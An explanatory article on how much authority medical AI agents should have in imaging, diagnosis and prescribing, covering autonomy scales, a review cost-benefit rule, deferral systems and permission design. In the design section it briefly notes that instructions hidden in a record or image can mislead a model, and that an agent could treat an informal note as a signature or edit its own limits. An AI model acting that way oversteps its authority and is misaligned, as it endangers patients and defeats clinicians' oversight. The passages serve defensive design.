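# AI agents in medical imaging, diagnosis and treatment: what they may do on their own and who answers for it

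## What medical AI agents do and what an authority boundary is

Medical AI agents are programs that carry out clinical work over several steps, such as reading a scan, looking up the patient's history, writing the report and booking the next appointment. Most run on a large language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text, and often images, and can follow instructions in ordinary language. Anyone who brings such a program into a hospital must decide which steps it may complete alone, which a clinician must approve, and who answers to the patient when a step goes wrong.

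### How an agent differs from a classifier

Radiology departments already use image classifiers, which are simpler than AI agents. A classifier takes one image and returns one output, such as the probability that a mammogram shows a tumour. A person then decides what to do with that output.

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools and reacting to what they return. *Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that runs in a loop, with access to outside tools and some freedom over which of them to use, when and how. Each turn of the loop begins with an observation, such as a page of the patient's record. The model reasons about the next step and acts, typically by querying a database or calling another program, and the result becomes the next observation.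 The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal, meets a critical error or uses up its budget. Some tools only fetch or process information, but most disputes about authority concern tools that change something outside the agent, such as an appointment book.

In *AI agents in radiology*, Koçak and Meşe (2025) compare a model with an agent in a hypothetical stroke case. The model gets a single brain scan and returns a sentence describing a blocked artery. The agent is told to evaluate the patient for acute stroke. It scores the first CT scan for early damage, opens the scan of the blood vessels to locate the blockage, and runs a tool that measures how much brain tissue doctors could still save. It then compares the figures with guidelines, writes a preliminary report and flags the patient for immediate review as a candidate for clot removal.

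Some of these systems have less freedom. Bluethgen and colleagues also call a workflow agentic when programmers fix the order of steps and the model makes only a few constrained choices, and they think this design suits many radiology tasks. With either design, the software works from images, old reports and tool outputs because it cannot observe the disease itself. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* that it must keep refining an estimate of the patient's true condition from this information. A mistake in an early step can therefore be used as evidence in a later step.

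### A patient with a lung nodule

Ruth Adler, an invented patient aged 61, has a chest CT for a persistent cough. The scan shows a solid nodule, 7 mm across, in the upper part of her right lung.

Nodules are spots on the lung up to 3 cm wide. According to *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a clinical review in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, they turn up on about a quarter of chest CTs, and about 5% are cancer. Among solid nodules under 8 mm, fewer than 2% are. Doctors still follow up small nodules because about 65% of patients with early lung cancer are alive after five years, compared with 10% of those with late disease. For a nodule like Adler's, the review recommends another CT after 6 to 12 months and, if nothing has changed, a further one at 18 to 24 months.

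That follow-up often doesn't happen. Zhou, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Utilization and Timeliness of Care in Patients With Incidentally Detected Lung Nodules*, traced 23,789 patients of a large Californian health system and found no documented follow-up imaging for 36.7% of them. These patients had nodules of 9 mm or more, larger than those of Adler's patients, and their scans date from 2006 to 2016. *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark*, a national study of patients diagnosed from 2018 to 2022, found that more than 30% had no follow-up CT within a year. Not all of these cases are failures. Among the Danish patients who were alive and free of cancer after about a year, those without a scan had a later lung cancer risk of under 1%. Still, software that tracks who is due for a scan has an obvious use.

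Suppose Adler's hospital gives the whole job to an agent. It reads her scan, fetches earlier ones, drafts the report, recommends a follow-up interval, orders the next CT, sends her a message and checks months later that the CT took place. Parts of this chain exist. *LungNoduleAgent* (2025) describes a research system with three components, which find nodules, write the CT report and assess the chance of cancer. *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports a pilot at six European hospitals in which software detected the nodules and human navigators tracked the follow-up. Zhu and colleagues judged in 2026 that no system yet ran the full sequence, from checking the image to scheduling follow-up, with minimal human oversight.

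### Five kinds of action

Adler's agent does five kinds of task, which differ in how soon a mistake affects her and whether anyone can undo it.

The agent *retrieves* when it fetches Adler's earlier scans. Retrieval changes nothing in her record, and anyone who notices a mistake can run the search again, but it can still affect later decisions about her care. A solid nodule that has stayed the same size for 18 to 24 months is probably benign, so a two-year-old scan showing the same 7 mm nodule could end the follow-up at once. If the agent misses that scan, Adler faces up to two years of unnecessary CTs. If it opens another patient's scan by mistake, she may miss follow-up she needs.

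It *drafts* when it turns its reading of the scan into a report. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), a proposed software design, includes a case almost identical to Adler's. The system shows the old and new measurements side by side, and the radiologist confirms or edits them before approving the sentence about a stable 7 mm nodule. An error in the draft cannot affect the patient until somebody signs it, and until then correcting it takes a few keystrokes. After signing, the radiologist can issue a correction, but another doctor may already have acted on the first version. Losing even a few words can cause harm. Bluethgen and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who reports a "12 mm part-solid ground-glass nodule", which calls for a CT in 3 to 6 months. One agent shortens this to a "ground-glass nodule", which calls for a CT in 6 to 12 months, and a second agent passes on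 a "pulmonary opacity", which has no clear recommendation.

It *recommends* when it proposes how long Adler should wait. A reviewer has no simple way to check that proposal against a correct answer. The most widely used follow-up guidelines, from an international group of chest-imaging specialists called the Fleischner Society, are meant to spare patients investigation if their cancer risk is below 1% and to have those above it investigated. *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* summarises a 2022 study in which Farjah and colleagues checked more than 5,000 patients and found that the recommendations matched those aims for 51% of them.

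A wrong interval takes effect slowly. According to *Navigating pulmonary nodules*, cancerous solid nodules double in volume in 400 days or fewer on average. At exactly 400 days, a 7 mm nodule would measure about 7.8 mm after six months, 8.6 mm after a year and 10.7 mm after two. The review treats growth of 1.5 mm as significant because manual measurements vary, so a six-month scan might not reveal the change. A clinician who notices a two-year interval in the first few months can shorten it with little harm, but lost time can't be recovered. This assumes that the recommendation goes to a clinician. If it goes straight to Adler, it affects her as soon as she reads it, and she has little means of checking it.

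An agent *stages an order* when it prepares a prescription, test or referral, such as a request for the next CT, that has no effect until a clinician signs it. Deleting the staged order undoes it completely. Acting on a staged order takes less effort than acting on a recommendation, because the doctor only has to sign the order rather than write it. A busy doctor may therefore sign without much checking.

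An agent *executes* when its action takes effect, for example when it books the CT or sends the message itself. Some of these actions are easier to reverse than others. The hospital can cancel a booking until the day of the scan, but it can't undo the radiation afterwards. Adler may read a message within minutes, and if it frightens her, a correction won't undo that. A scan can also lead to procedures that nobody can reverse, such as a biopsy. Zhou and colleagues counted 2,361 needle biopsies through the chest wall, of which 1,169 were in patients whose nodules were benign.

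If the agent marks Adler's follow-up as complete at the final check, months later, it has executed an action, not just retrieved information, and nothing would alert anyone to a mistake. A nodule that the agent misses at the start would also go unnoticed, because it never enters the list that staff monitor. A hospital team's proposal in *Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Demonstration Projects 2025*, a programme of the University of California, San Francisco, names this as a primary risk of tracking nodules with AI. As a safeguard, the team has the doctor who ordered the scan still receive the result by the usual route.

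Risk depends on both the kind of action and the harm a wrong output would do. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that sets no policy, takes account of both. Innolitics, a consultancy, lists some of the FDA's examples in its summary, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks as lower risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks as high risk, although it is only information.

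### The boundary and the forms of review

An authority boundary separates the actions an agent may take itself from those that need a clinician's decision. Bluethgen and colleagues describe two designs in one article that place this boundary differently. For lung-cancer screening, the agent prepares the report, and the radiologist reviews the nodules and signs the report. For follow-up scheduling, the agent contacts the patient, offers times and completes the booking, and a radiologist approves the scan settings only where needed. Some authors grade autonomy in levels, and engineers can enforce a boundary through the permissions they give the software, but in practice Adler needs to know which of her agent's actions must wait for a person's decision.

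Under *prior review*, a clinician approves each output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist signs the report and a doctor signs the order. Under *retrospective review*, the action takes effect first and a clinician checks it afterwards. For example, the agent books a CT at night and a nurse checks the week's bookings on Friday. An *autonomous action* is one that takes effect before any clinician has reviewed that individual case. The CT bookings are therefore autonomous, even though a nurse checks them later. With some other autonomous actions, nobody ever reviews the individual case.

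Retrospective review protects a patient only if it happens while the error can still be reversed. A review a week later is soon enough for a CT due in six months, but far too late for a message, let alone a stroke drug.

*Escalation* means that the agent stops and hands the case to a clinician. It lets a hospital give an agent routine cases and keep the difficult ones for clinicians, provided the agent can tell them apart. In one failure that Bluethgen and colleagues list, the detection program crashes and the agent reads the failed output as "no nodules", so it would not escalate the case. If the agent escalates every case, clinicians still do all the work. Innolitics reports that the FDA paper treats both too much and too little escalation as failures.

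### Counting the errors

Whether an agent could clear nodules alone depends partly on how often it misses cancer and how often it flags patients who don't have it. Suppose a hospital tests an agent on 1,000 patients with nodules, of whom 50 have cancer, matching the 5% rate in the clinical review. The agent either flags each patient for investigation or clears them. The results are invented.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
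|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Cleared | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases a test flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases it clears, 760 of 950, or 80%. *Negative predictive value* is the share of cleared cases that are free of the disease, 760 of 765, or 99.3%.

The 99.3% is a weaker reason than it looks to let the agent close cleared cases by itself, because cancer is rare in this group. An agent that cleared all 1,000 patients without looking at a single scan would score 95%. In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean 20 missed cancers among 660 cleared patients. The risk for a cleared patient would rise from about 1 in 150 to 1 in 33. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*,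 say a test's usefulness depends on the patients it will serve, the threshold at which it flags a case, and the consequences of each type of error. A lower threshold would catch some of the five cancers missed in the first group but send more healthy people for investigation.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, needs the same caution. Morton's *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations* describes an agent at Parkland Health, a hospital system in Dallas, that searches radiology reports for recommended follow-up scans. On 10,000 reports, it found 6.18 times as many studies needing follow-up as the existing manual system, with an accuracy of 98.7%. The first number is more informative, because a program that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate if only 2 reports in 100 contained such a recommendation.

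These measures also describe one output at a time, but Adler's agent takes seven steps. If each step were independent and correct 98% of the time, all seven would be correct for about 87% of patients. In practice the steps are not independent, because a later step may catch an earlier mistake or build on it.

The evidence has to show which actions an agent can take safely without prior review. It also has to show whether the person held responsible for an error has enough time, access to the images and the power to stop the action. A radiologist may have to answer for a report she signed after a few seconds' glance, or for a CT that the agent booked under her name while she was asleep.

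## Theory: which actions an agent could be allowed to take alone

Regulators, medical associations and researchers have published many scales for ranking what medical software does, most of them based on how independently it acts, how much harm a mistake would do, or both. These scales help a hospital see which of an agent's actions need the most care. But a hospital can't decide from the ranking alone whether a clinician should review a particular action, because that also depends on how many errors the clinician would catch and what the review would cost.

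### The FDA's grid

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 sets out a possible grid for classifying software by its activity and its consequences. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes activity as the horizontal axis and consequences, from limited to severe, as the vertical axis. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: non-directive information, action-directing information, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. Risk rises as the software moves towards full autonomy and as the consequences become more severe.

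A score for a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event is non-directive, and MedTech Dive reports that the paper ranks such output as the lowest risk. Advice to take a particular step is action-directing, and its risk depends heavily on the consequences. According to Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting a long-acting insulin ranks high, like the chest-pain advice mentioned earlier. The risk of autonomous actions varies in the same way, and the throat antibiotics rank below the stroke drug.

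The FDA treats the difference between informing and directing as a continuum. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output may become more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". A message telling Ruth Adler that most small lung nodules are benign only informs her. If it adds that patients with scans like hers have their next CT in six months, she will probably take that as an instruction, and closing advice to talk to her doctor may not change this. Chatbots are even harder to place on the continuum. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive over several turns, so its first reply is a poor guide to its risk.

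The FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, since patients may be less able to judge an output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to presuming that it does. The Chamber argues that a tool that gives a patient something to discuss at her next appointment is very different from one that recommends changing her medication now. It wants the grid to consider how urgent the decision is, whether a human reviews the output first, and how qualified that person is. The Chamber represents manufacturers, who would benefit from lighter requirements, but this argument is sound, because a message that a radiologist has approved is safer for Adler than the same message sent without review.

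It also criticizes the paper for giving no objective criteria for placing a product on either axis. Two companies could then classify similar devices differently, and sharp lines between regions would tempt companies to design around them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the regions correspond to the three existing risk classes for devices. The FDA has received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

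Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, a standard for managing device risk that considers the probability and severity of harm. She treats activity as a substitute for probability, because more autonomy means less oversight and a greater chance that an error does harm. The substitute is a rough one. An autonomous program that errs once in 10,000 cases harms fewer patients than a supervised one whose errors get past the supervisor once in 300 cases, yet the grid places the autonomous program higher on the activity axis.

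### What other scales measure

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four risk tiers, R0 to R3, based on how severe a harm would be and how directly it would follow from the agent's output. Directness overlaps with the FDA's activity axis. If an agent suggests the wrong dose, a doctor has to act on it before the patient is harmed, whereas an agent that controls the pump can harm the patient directly.

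The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the billing codes US doctors use, and an appendix to them sorts AI services into three categories. *Assistive* software detects relevant data, such as a suspicious spot on an image, without analysing it. *Augmentative* software analyses or measures the data. In both cases a physician interprets the result. *Autonomous* software interprets the data and reaches its own conclusion, and the appendix divides this category into three levels. At the lowest level, the software offers options that a physician must act on. At the middle level, it begins to act but lets the physician override it. At the highest level, it goes ahead unless a physician takes the initiative to contest it.

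The AMA therefore calls some software autonomous even though it can't change a patient's treatment without a doctor. On the FDA's grid, the same software would only direct action, so the meaning of "autonomous" depends on which scale the writer is using. The AMA categories also don't measure harm, although the AMA called for risk-based oversight in August 2026.

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* ranks tools by their autonomy. A level 0 tool has none, a level 1 tool marks findings or saves time, and a level 2 tool makes recommendations that a clinician approves or rejects. The scale also records a tool's operating domain, meaning the tasks and conditions it is permitted for, so one agent could have a high level for booking scans and a low one for reading them.

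Speakers at the Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 conference on AI presented a five-level scale, from systems that only observe to systems that operate fully on their own. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR* reports that they agreed the top three levels need tighter oversight. Hatim Abdulhussein, who runs an innovation body within England's National Health Service, described twelve further dimensions of risk that his team had built, including the agent's reach, how long it runs and what data it can access. These dimensions can distinguish between agents at the same autonomy level. Suppose two agents both book CTs without review. One has access to a single clinic's calendar for an hour a day, and the other runs for months with access to every record in the hospital. A fault in the second could affect far more patients.

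| Scheme | What moves software up the scale |
|---|---|
| FDA grid | It directs or takes action with less supervision; an error would have graver consequences |
| R0 to R3, in Xu and colleagues | Harm would be more severe and follow more directly |
| AMA categories | It draws its own conclusions, then acts unless a physician objects |
| Five levels at the Royal College conference | It operates with less human control |
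| Twelve dimensions at the same conference | Among others: it reaches further, runs longer or touches more data |

Some schemes rank applications almost entirely by their consequences. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* puts drug dosing, ventilator settings and end-of-life decisions in its highest tier. It moves applications up based on clinical consequence rather than technical sophistication, so a better model would gain no authority. *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance* instead calculates a risk score and divides it into five tiers, with cutoffs at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A tool scoring 0.59 counts as moderate risk and one scoring 0.61 as high, which is the kind of abrupt cutoff that worries the Chamber of Commerce.

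An action's risk grade can also change from one patient to the next. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* classes booking a follow-up visit as a usually low-risk task that software may automate, but as riskier if the patient has recently had low blood pressure, severe symptoms or rising creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys. A hospital that grants permission by type of action alone would apply the same rule to these patients as to everyone else.

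### When review is worth its cost

Suppose an agent gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong. If a clinician reviews every decision before it takes effect, a share *q* is still wrong. Each error that takes effect does harm *L* on average. Each review takes clinician time and may do harm through delay, and *c* is the total of the two. *L* and *c* must be in the same units, so somebody has to put a value on injury and death.

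If the agent acts alone, the expected cost per case is pL. With review it is qL + c. Acting alone is better when pL is less than qL + c, or

L(p − q) < c.

The left side is the harm that review prevents in an average case. In an example with invented numbers, an agent errs in 0.5% of cases, reviewers bring this down to 0.3%, and a review costs 15.

| Harm per error (L) | Agent alone (pL) | Agent with review (qL + c) | Harm prevented by review | Better choice |
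|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5,000 | 25 | 15 + 15 = 30 | 10 | Drop review |
| 20,000 | 100 | 60 + 15 = 75 | 40 | Keep review |

The agent is equally accurate in both rows. The choice changes when the harm per error reaches 7,500, where review prevents exactly as much harm as it causes. Most of the grading schemes give some information about L, and the activity steps show whether p or q applies, but a hospital also needs c and the difference between the two error rates to find the boundary.

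That difference depends on the reviewers. They may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or their own better judgement. If they leave 0.45% of decisions wrong instead of 0.3%, review prevents harm of only 10 when L is 20,000, and is no longer worthwhile under the rule. If they overturn so many correct decisions that q is higher than p, review does harm even if it takes no time or money.

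The agent's expected harm is still 100 per case and the review has become useless, so this does not show that the agent is safe. The hospital could improve the review or take the agent away, but the rule as written covers neither option. Suppose a clinician working without the agent errs in 0.2% of cases and costs 40 per case. At an L of 20,000, her total is 80, slightly worse than the 75 for the agent with proper review. When L is above 25,000, her total is the lowest of the three.

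Delay can favour letting the agent act alone. If waiting for a clinician raised c to 60, the agent should do so even at an L of 20,000. In a stroke, both L and c are large, because the wrong drug can kill and so can waiting for the right one. Schemes based only on the consequences of a wrong action leave out the danger of waiting. The intensive-care framework would keep an agent away from the decisions where waiting does the most harm. Its justification is that such tasks exceed the validated abilities of general-purpose language models, which amounts to a claim that p is high or unknown. If so, better evidence about p should be able to change the verdict.

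The hospital saves c by dropping review, while the patient bears most of L. A hospital that counts only its own costs will include an injury to Adler only to the extent that she can recover damages or the hospital's reputation suffers. It will then set L too low and drop review too early, even if its arithmetic is correct.

### Why a boundary may not transfer to another clinic

A hypothetical agent clears chest X-rays it finds normal and passes the rest to a radiologist. It clears 28% of the normal films and wrongly clears 0.2% of the abnormal ones. Two clinics, each with 10,000 films, want to use it.

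| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal films | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Abnormal films | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Normal films cleared (28%) | 1,680 | 840 |
| Abnormal films cleared (0.2%) | 8 | 14 |
| All cleared films | 1,688 | 854 |
| Share of cleared films that are wrong | 0.47% | 1.64% |

With the same software, a film cleared in clinic B is about three and a half times as likely to have been cleared wrongly as one in clinic A. The agent also saves the radiologists less work in clinic B, because it clears only about 9% of the films there, compared with 17% in clinic A.

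The decision rule can allow the agent to act alone in one clinic but not in the other. Suppose a radiologist who read the cleared films would catch half of the missed abnormalities, at a cost of 15 per film, and each missed abnormality does harm of 5,000. Review then prevents harm of about 12 per film in clinic A and 41 in clinic B. Because review costs more than the harm it prevents in clinic A, the agent can clear films alone there, but it should not do so in clinic B. A regulator that approved the agent for "clearing normal chest X-rays" on evidence from clinic A would also have approved a much riskier action in clinic B.

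Even this assumes that the 28% and the 0.2% stay the same, which they may not. Clinic B's patients may have subtler disease, or its scanner may be older. A single clinic can also change over time. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, warn of *silent failure*, in which software seems to work normally while its performance declines because the patients, the data or the way staff work have changed. A boundary that suited clinic A last year would then need to be rechecked this year on the clinic's own films.

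### What an average leaves out

The rule multiplies an average error rate by an average harm, so it gives the same result whether mistakes are scattered or happen all at once. An agent that handles 100,000 cases a year with independent errors in 0.5% of them will make about 500 mistakes, rarely fewer than 450 or more than 550. Another agent with the same caseload might make no mistakes in almost every year but have a 1 in 200 chance each year of a faulty update that makes it wrong in every case. It would also average 500 mistakes a year. A hospital could reasonably pay much more to avoid the second agent than the first, since a year with 100,000 mistakes would overwhelm any effort to find the patients and treat them.

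A clinician who checked the first hundred cases after each update would immediately find a fault this large, with far less work than reviewing all 100,000. The same check could easily miss a fault that affects only one patient in a thousand, so it would still be useful to limit how many cases the agent may handle between reviews.

Averages can also hide a group of patients for whom the agent works badly. Suppose it errs in 0.4% of cases for 90% of patients and in 1.4% of cases for the other 10%. The overall rate is still 0.5%. If review brings the rate down to 0.3% for everyone, then at an L of 5,000 it prevents harm of 5 per patient in the large group and 55 in the small one. The average is 10, below the cost of 15, so the rule would drop review for all of them, even though review was worth more than three times its cost for the small group.

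Yang and colleagues list poor representation of some groups in training data as a cause of such differences, and note that existing frameworks rarely set standards for reporting performance by group. At the Royal College conference, the AI researcher Panagiotis Kouvaros described a triage agent that correctly flags a heart attack when the patient describes it in textbook terms, but may classify the same case as a low-urgency muscle complaint if the patient uses different words. People who describe pain in less textbook language would then face more risk.

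A hospital can apply the rule to each patient group separately if it has enough cases from each. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 0.5%, a tester must see about 600 cases in a row without an error. The number is the same for a group from which the hospital sees only 50 patients a year.

Late harm distorts the calculation in a different way, because a hospital can count only the errors it knows about. If Adler's agent misses a cancerous nodule, the case looks like a success until she falls ill. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 0.5% without review and 0.3% with it, but only one error in five has come to light after a year in either case. The rates will then appear to be 0.1% and 0.06%. At an L of 20,000, review seems to prevent harm of 8 rather than 40, and the hospital drops it. Waiting for incident reports won't correct this soon. Yang and colleagues observe that conventional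 monitoring focuses on separate, reportable events and is poorly suited to gradual deterioration. For actions whose errors surface late, somebody has to look for them, for example by repeating scans or linking records to a cancer registry.

### Letting software choose which cases to hand over

Under the rule so far, the hospital reviews either every case or none. A better arrangement would let the agent act alone where it is reliable and hand over the cases where a clinician would do better. The rule then uses estimates of p and q for each case, and the agent acts alone only where reviewing that case would prevent too little harm to justify the review.

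The oldest method considers only the machine's uncertainty. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, analysed programs that decline to classify an input when that uncertainty is too high. Xu and colleagues describe a recent agent of this type, TrustEHRAgent, which answers questions from patient databases but abstains when its estimated confidence is low. But a case that is difficult for the software may be just as difficult for the doctor, and handing it over then takes time without any benefit. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore trained a model to take account of the human decision-maker's accuracy as well as its own, an approach known as learning to defer.

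*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to medical images with a system called CoDoC. CoDoC works on top of an existing image classifier and doesn't need the image itself. Developers give it the classifier's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for a set of past cases, and it learns at which scores the classifier was more reliable than the clinician. Suppose the classifier was right in 99.8% of cases scoring below 0.1, and clinicians in 99.5% of them. CoDoC would accept the classifier's answer there. If the classifier was right in 70% of cases scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, and clinicians in 85%, CoDoC would send those cases to a clinician.

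The researchers tested CoDoC on stored cases from a UK breast-screening programme, where two people read each mammogram and an arbitration step settles disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms with the same rate of missed cancers, and would have reduced clinicians' work by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms by 5 to 15% at the same miss rate, but only for three of the five commercial classifiers tested, so whether deferral helps depends on the classifier it is used with. CoDoC did not affect any patient's care in these tests, and the clinicians had made their decisions under ordinary conditions.

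That last point matters because a radiologist who used to read a mixture of easy and hard films would get mostly hard ones under deferral, and her error rate on them may differ from the one in the training data. She may also be better or worse than the clinicians whose decisions trained the system. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem with a method that adapts to an unfamiliar expert from a small sample of that expert's decisions.

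Confident mistakes are a more serious problem. If the software is wrong and gives an extreme score, CoDoC will accept the answer, unless its past cases included enough mistakes of that kind. A new scanner or a rare disease can produce errors that the past cases don't contain. Once the system is in use, no clinician reads the cases CoDoC leaves to the software, so the hospital stops collecting the clinician readings that would reveal these errors.

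Some newer systems send advice along with the cases they defer. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) describes a language model that defers uncertain cases to a human with guidance. This could save the clinician time. But a clinician who gets a case without the model's opinion has to form her own, and including that opinion could bring automation bias back into the cases where the software is least reliable.

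### Separate cases for AI and radiologists

In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that radiologists and AI systems should have separate roles. They contend that having both work on the same interpretation has not brought the expected gains, because radiologists may ignore correct AI findings and accept wrong ones. In one arrangement they propose, the AI system gathers the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the images. In another, the radiologist interprets the images first and the AI system then drafts the report. In the most far-reaching arrangement, the AI system handles some cases from start to finish and radiologists read others.

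The decision rule explains the appeal of dividing cases. Where q is close to p, a hospital pays for a review that prevents almost nothing, and the radiologist could spend the time on films where she makes a difference. In clinic A, she would read 8,312 films instead of 10,000. But the argument assumes that poor review can't be improved. If radiologists do badly because the software shows them its answer too early, the hospital could have them record their own reading first. This takes longer than a quick approval, and the hospital would then have to use the rule to compare dividing cases with the improved review.

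Dividing the cases also makes accurate sorting very important, because if the software wrongly assigns a film to the AI system, nobody looks at it again. Clinic A might try to catch such mistakes by having a radiologist read a random 5% of the cleared films, or about 84. Since only 8 of the 1,688 cleared films are wrong, the sample has roughly a two in three chance of containing none of them. A small audit will catch a gross fault in the software, but it can barely measure a low error rate, and it does nothing for patients whose films fall outside the sample.

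When a radiologist and an AI system read a film jointly, the radiologist signs the report and is at least nominally responsible for it. If the AI system reads the film alone, no clinician has formed an opinion that they could be asked to defend. Abdulhussein said at the Royal College conference that "every agent should be paired with a human". Letting an AI system read some films alone is compatible with this only if the paired human answers for the agent as a whole, including which cases it may take and how its results are checked. That person would need the power to give the AI system fewer films or stop using it, and enough information about the films it has cleared to know when to do so.

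## Design: how limits are built into clinical software

Once a hospital has decided the limits of an agent's authority, it has to enforce them. It can state them in the agent's instructions or build them into other software that the agent has to go through.

Suppose Ruth Adler also takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure. Her home readings are too high, and an agent monitoring them proposes raising the dose to 20 mg. Because lisinopril can raise potassium in the blood to a dangerous level, her hospital requires a recent potassium result before any increase. It also requires a doctor's signature on every prescription. The hospital's rules and figures are invented.

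### Instructed and enforced limits

An instruction, such as "never send a prescription that a doctor hasn't signed", is text that the model reads along with everything else. It makes the forbidden action less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, the model might find a note in which Adler's doctor wrote "happy to go up to 20 if still high" and treat that as a signature.

With an enforced limit, the model can only request an action, and a separate program that the model cannot alter decides whether to carry it out. If the agent has no login for the pharmacy's system, it can't send Adler's prescription there, however it interprets the doctor's note. Instructions hidden in a patient's record or in an image can also mislead a model, which is another reason to enforce limits outside it.

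Enforcement works only for limits that a program can check. Blocking doses above 40 mg is easy, but it would be hard to program a block on increases for a patient who seems muddled about which tablets she takes, so that limit has to remain an instruction or a clinician's job. The agent must also have no access to the settings, because the 40 mg ceiling is only an instruction if the agent can edit the file that contains it.

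### From the proposal to the pharmacy

The first limit on Adler's agent is its list of permitted tools. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test environment for medical agents, has one group of tools that reads the record and another that creates medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes another test environment with 18 tools, nine of which read the record and three of which write to it. Adler's agent could manage with tools that read her measurements and prescriptions and stage a new prescription. A short list has a drawback, because an agent with no messaging tool can't ask Adler whether she has been taking her tablets.

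The health record system applies the next limit. Many hospital systems exchange records in a format called FHIR, and a companion standard, SMART on FHIR, governs what outside programs may do with them. *SMART App Launch*, the specification from the standards body HL7, defines permissions called scopes. Each scope names a type of record and the permitted operations: create (c), read (r), update (u), delete (d) and search (s). Adler's agent would need three scopes.

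| Scope | What it permits | Use in Adler's case |
|---|---|---|
| patient/Observation.rs | Read and search measurements and laboratory results | Find her blood pressure and potassium |
| patient/MedicationRequest.rs | Read and search prescriptions | Find her current dose |
| patient/MedicationRequest.c | Create a prescription request | Stage the order for 20 mg |

Without the letters u and d, the agent can't change or delete her existing prescription. But scopes are coarse. In HL7's example, an app that needs to add blood pressure readings also gets permission to add every other kind of observation. Likewise, permission to create prescription requests covers both 20 mg of lisinopril and 200 mg of morphine. The current version of the standard lets a hospital narrow a scope with a condition, for example to laboratory results only, but HL7 is still seeking agreement on which conditions servers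 should commonly support.

What an agent can do in the record also depends on whose access rights it uses. If it runs under a doctor's login with full user-level scopes, it can do anything in the record that the doctor can. System-level scopes are meant for software that runs with no user present, and the hospital sets a policy that limits what that program may do. System-level scopes are the better choice for an agent that works at night, because its rights need not match any doctor's.

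Permissions can cause mistakes. A server may report that a search succeeded while leaving out results that the agent is not permitted to see. If Adler's latest potassium result is among them, the agent gets an older one, with no sign that anything is missing.

A separate program then checks the dose. Suppose the hospital allows increases of up to 10 mg at a time and 40 mg in total, and requires a normal potassium result from the past 14 days. The program should have full access to laboratory results so that it can look up the potassium itself rather than accept the agent's figure, and it should stop if the result is missing. It would block a prescription for 200 mg, but it would allow one for 20 mg even if Adler had been fainting when she stood up, unless somebody had written a rule about fainting.

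If the proposal passes, it becomes a staged order. The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) calls this "draft-and-queue". Adler's doctor finds the prescription in her queue, and her signature releases it to the pharmacy. The agent must not have signing credentials. Any later change to the order also has to cancel the signature, or the agent could alter the dose after the doctor approved it.

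Suppose instead that Adler's potassium is high. Blocking the order would leave her blood pressure untreated, so the high result should also trigger escalation to her doctor. A fixed trigger like this works even if the model doesn't recognise that it can't handle the case. In *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging*, Rahmim, Bayasi and colleagues (2026) want imaging agents to hand over cases outside their reliable range, but acknowledge that current systems lack robust ways to recognise where that range ends. Fixed triggers, however, cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated.

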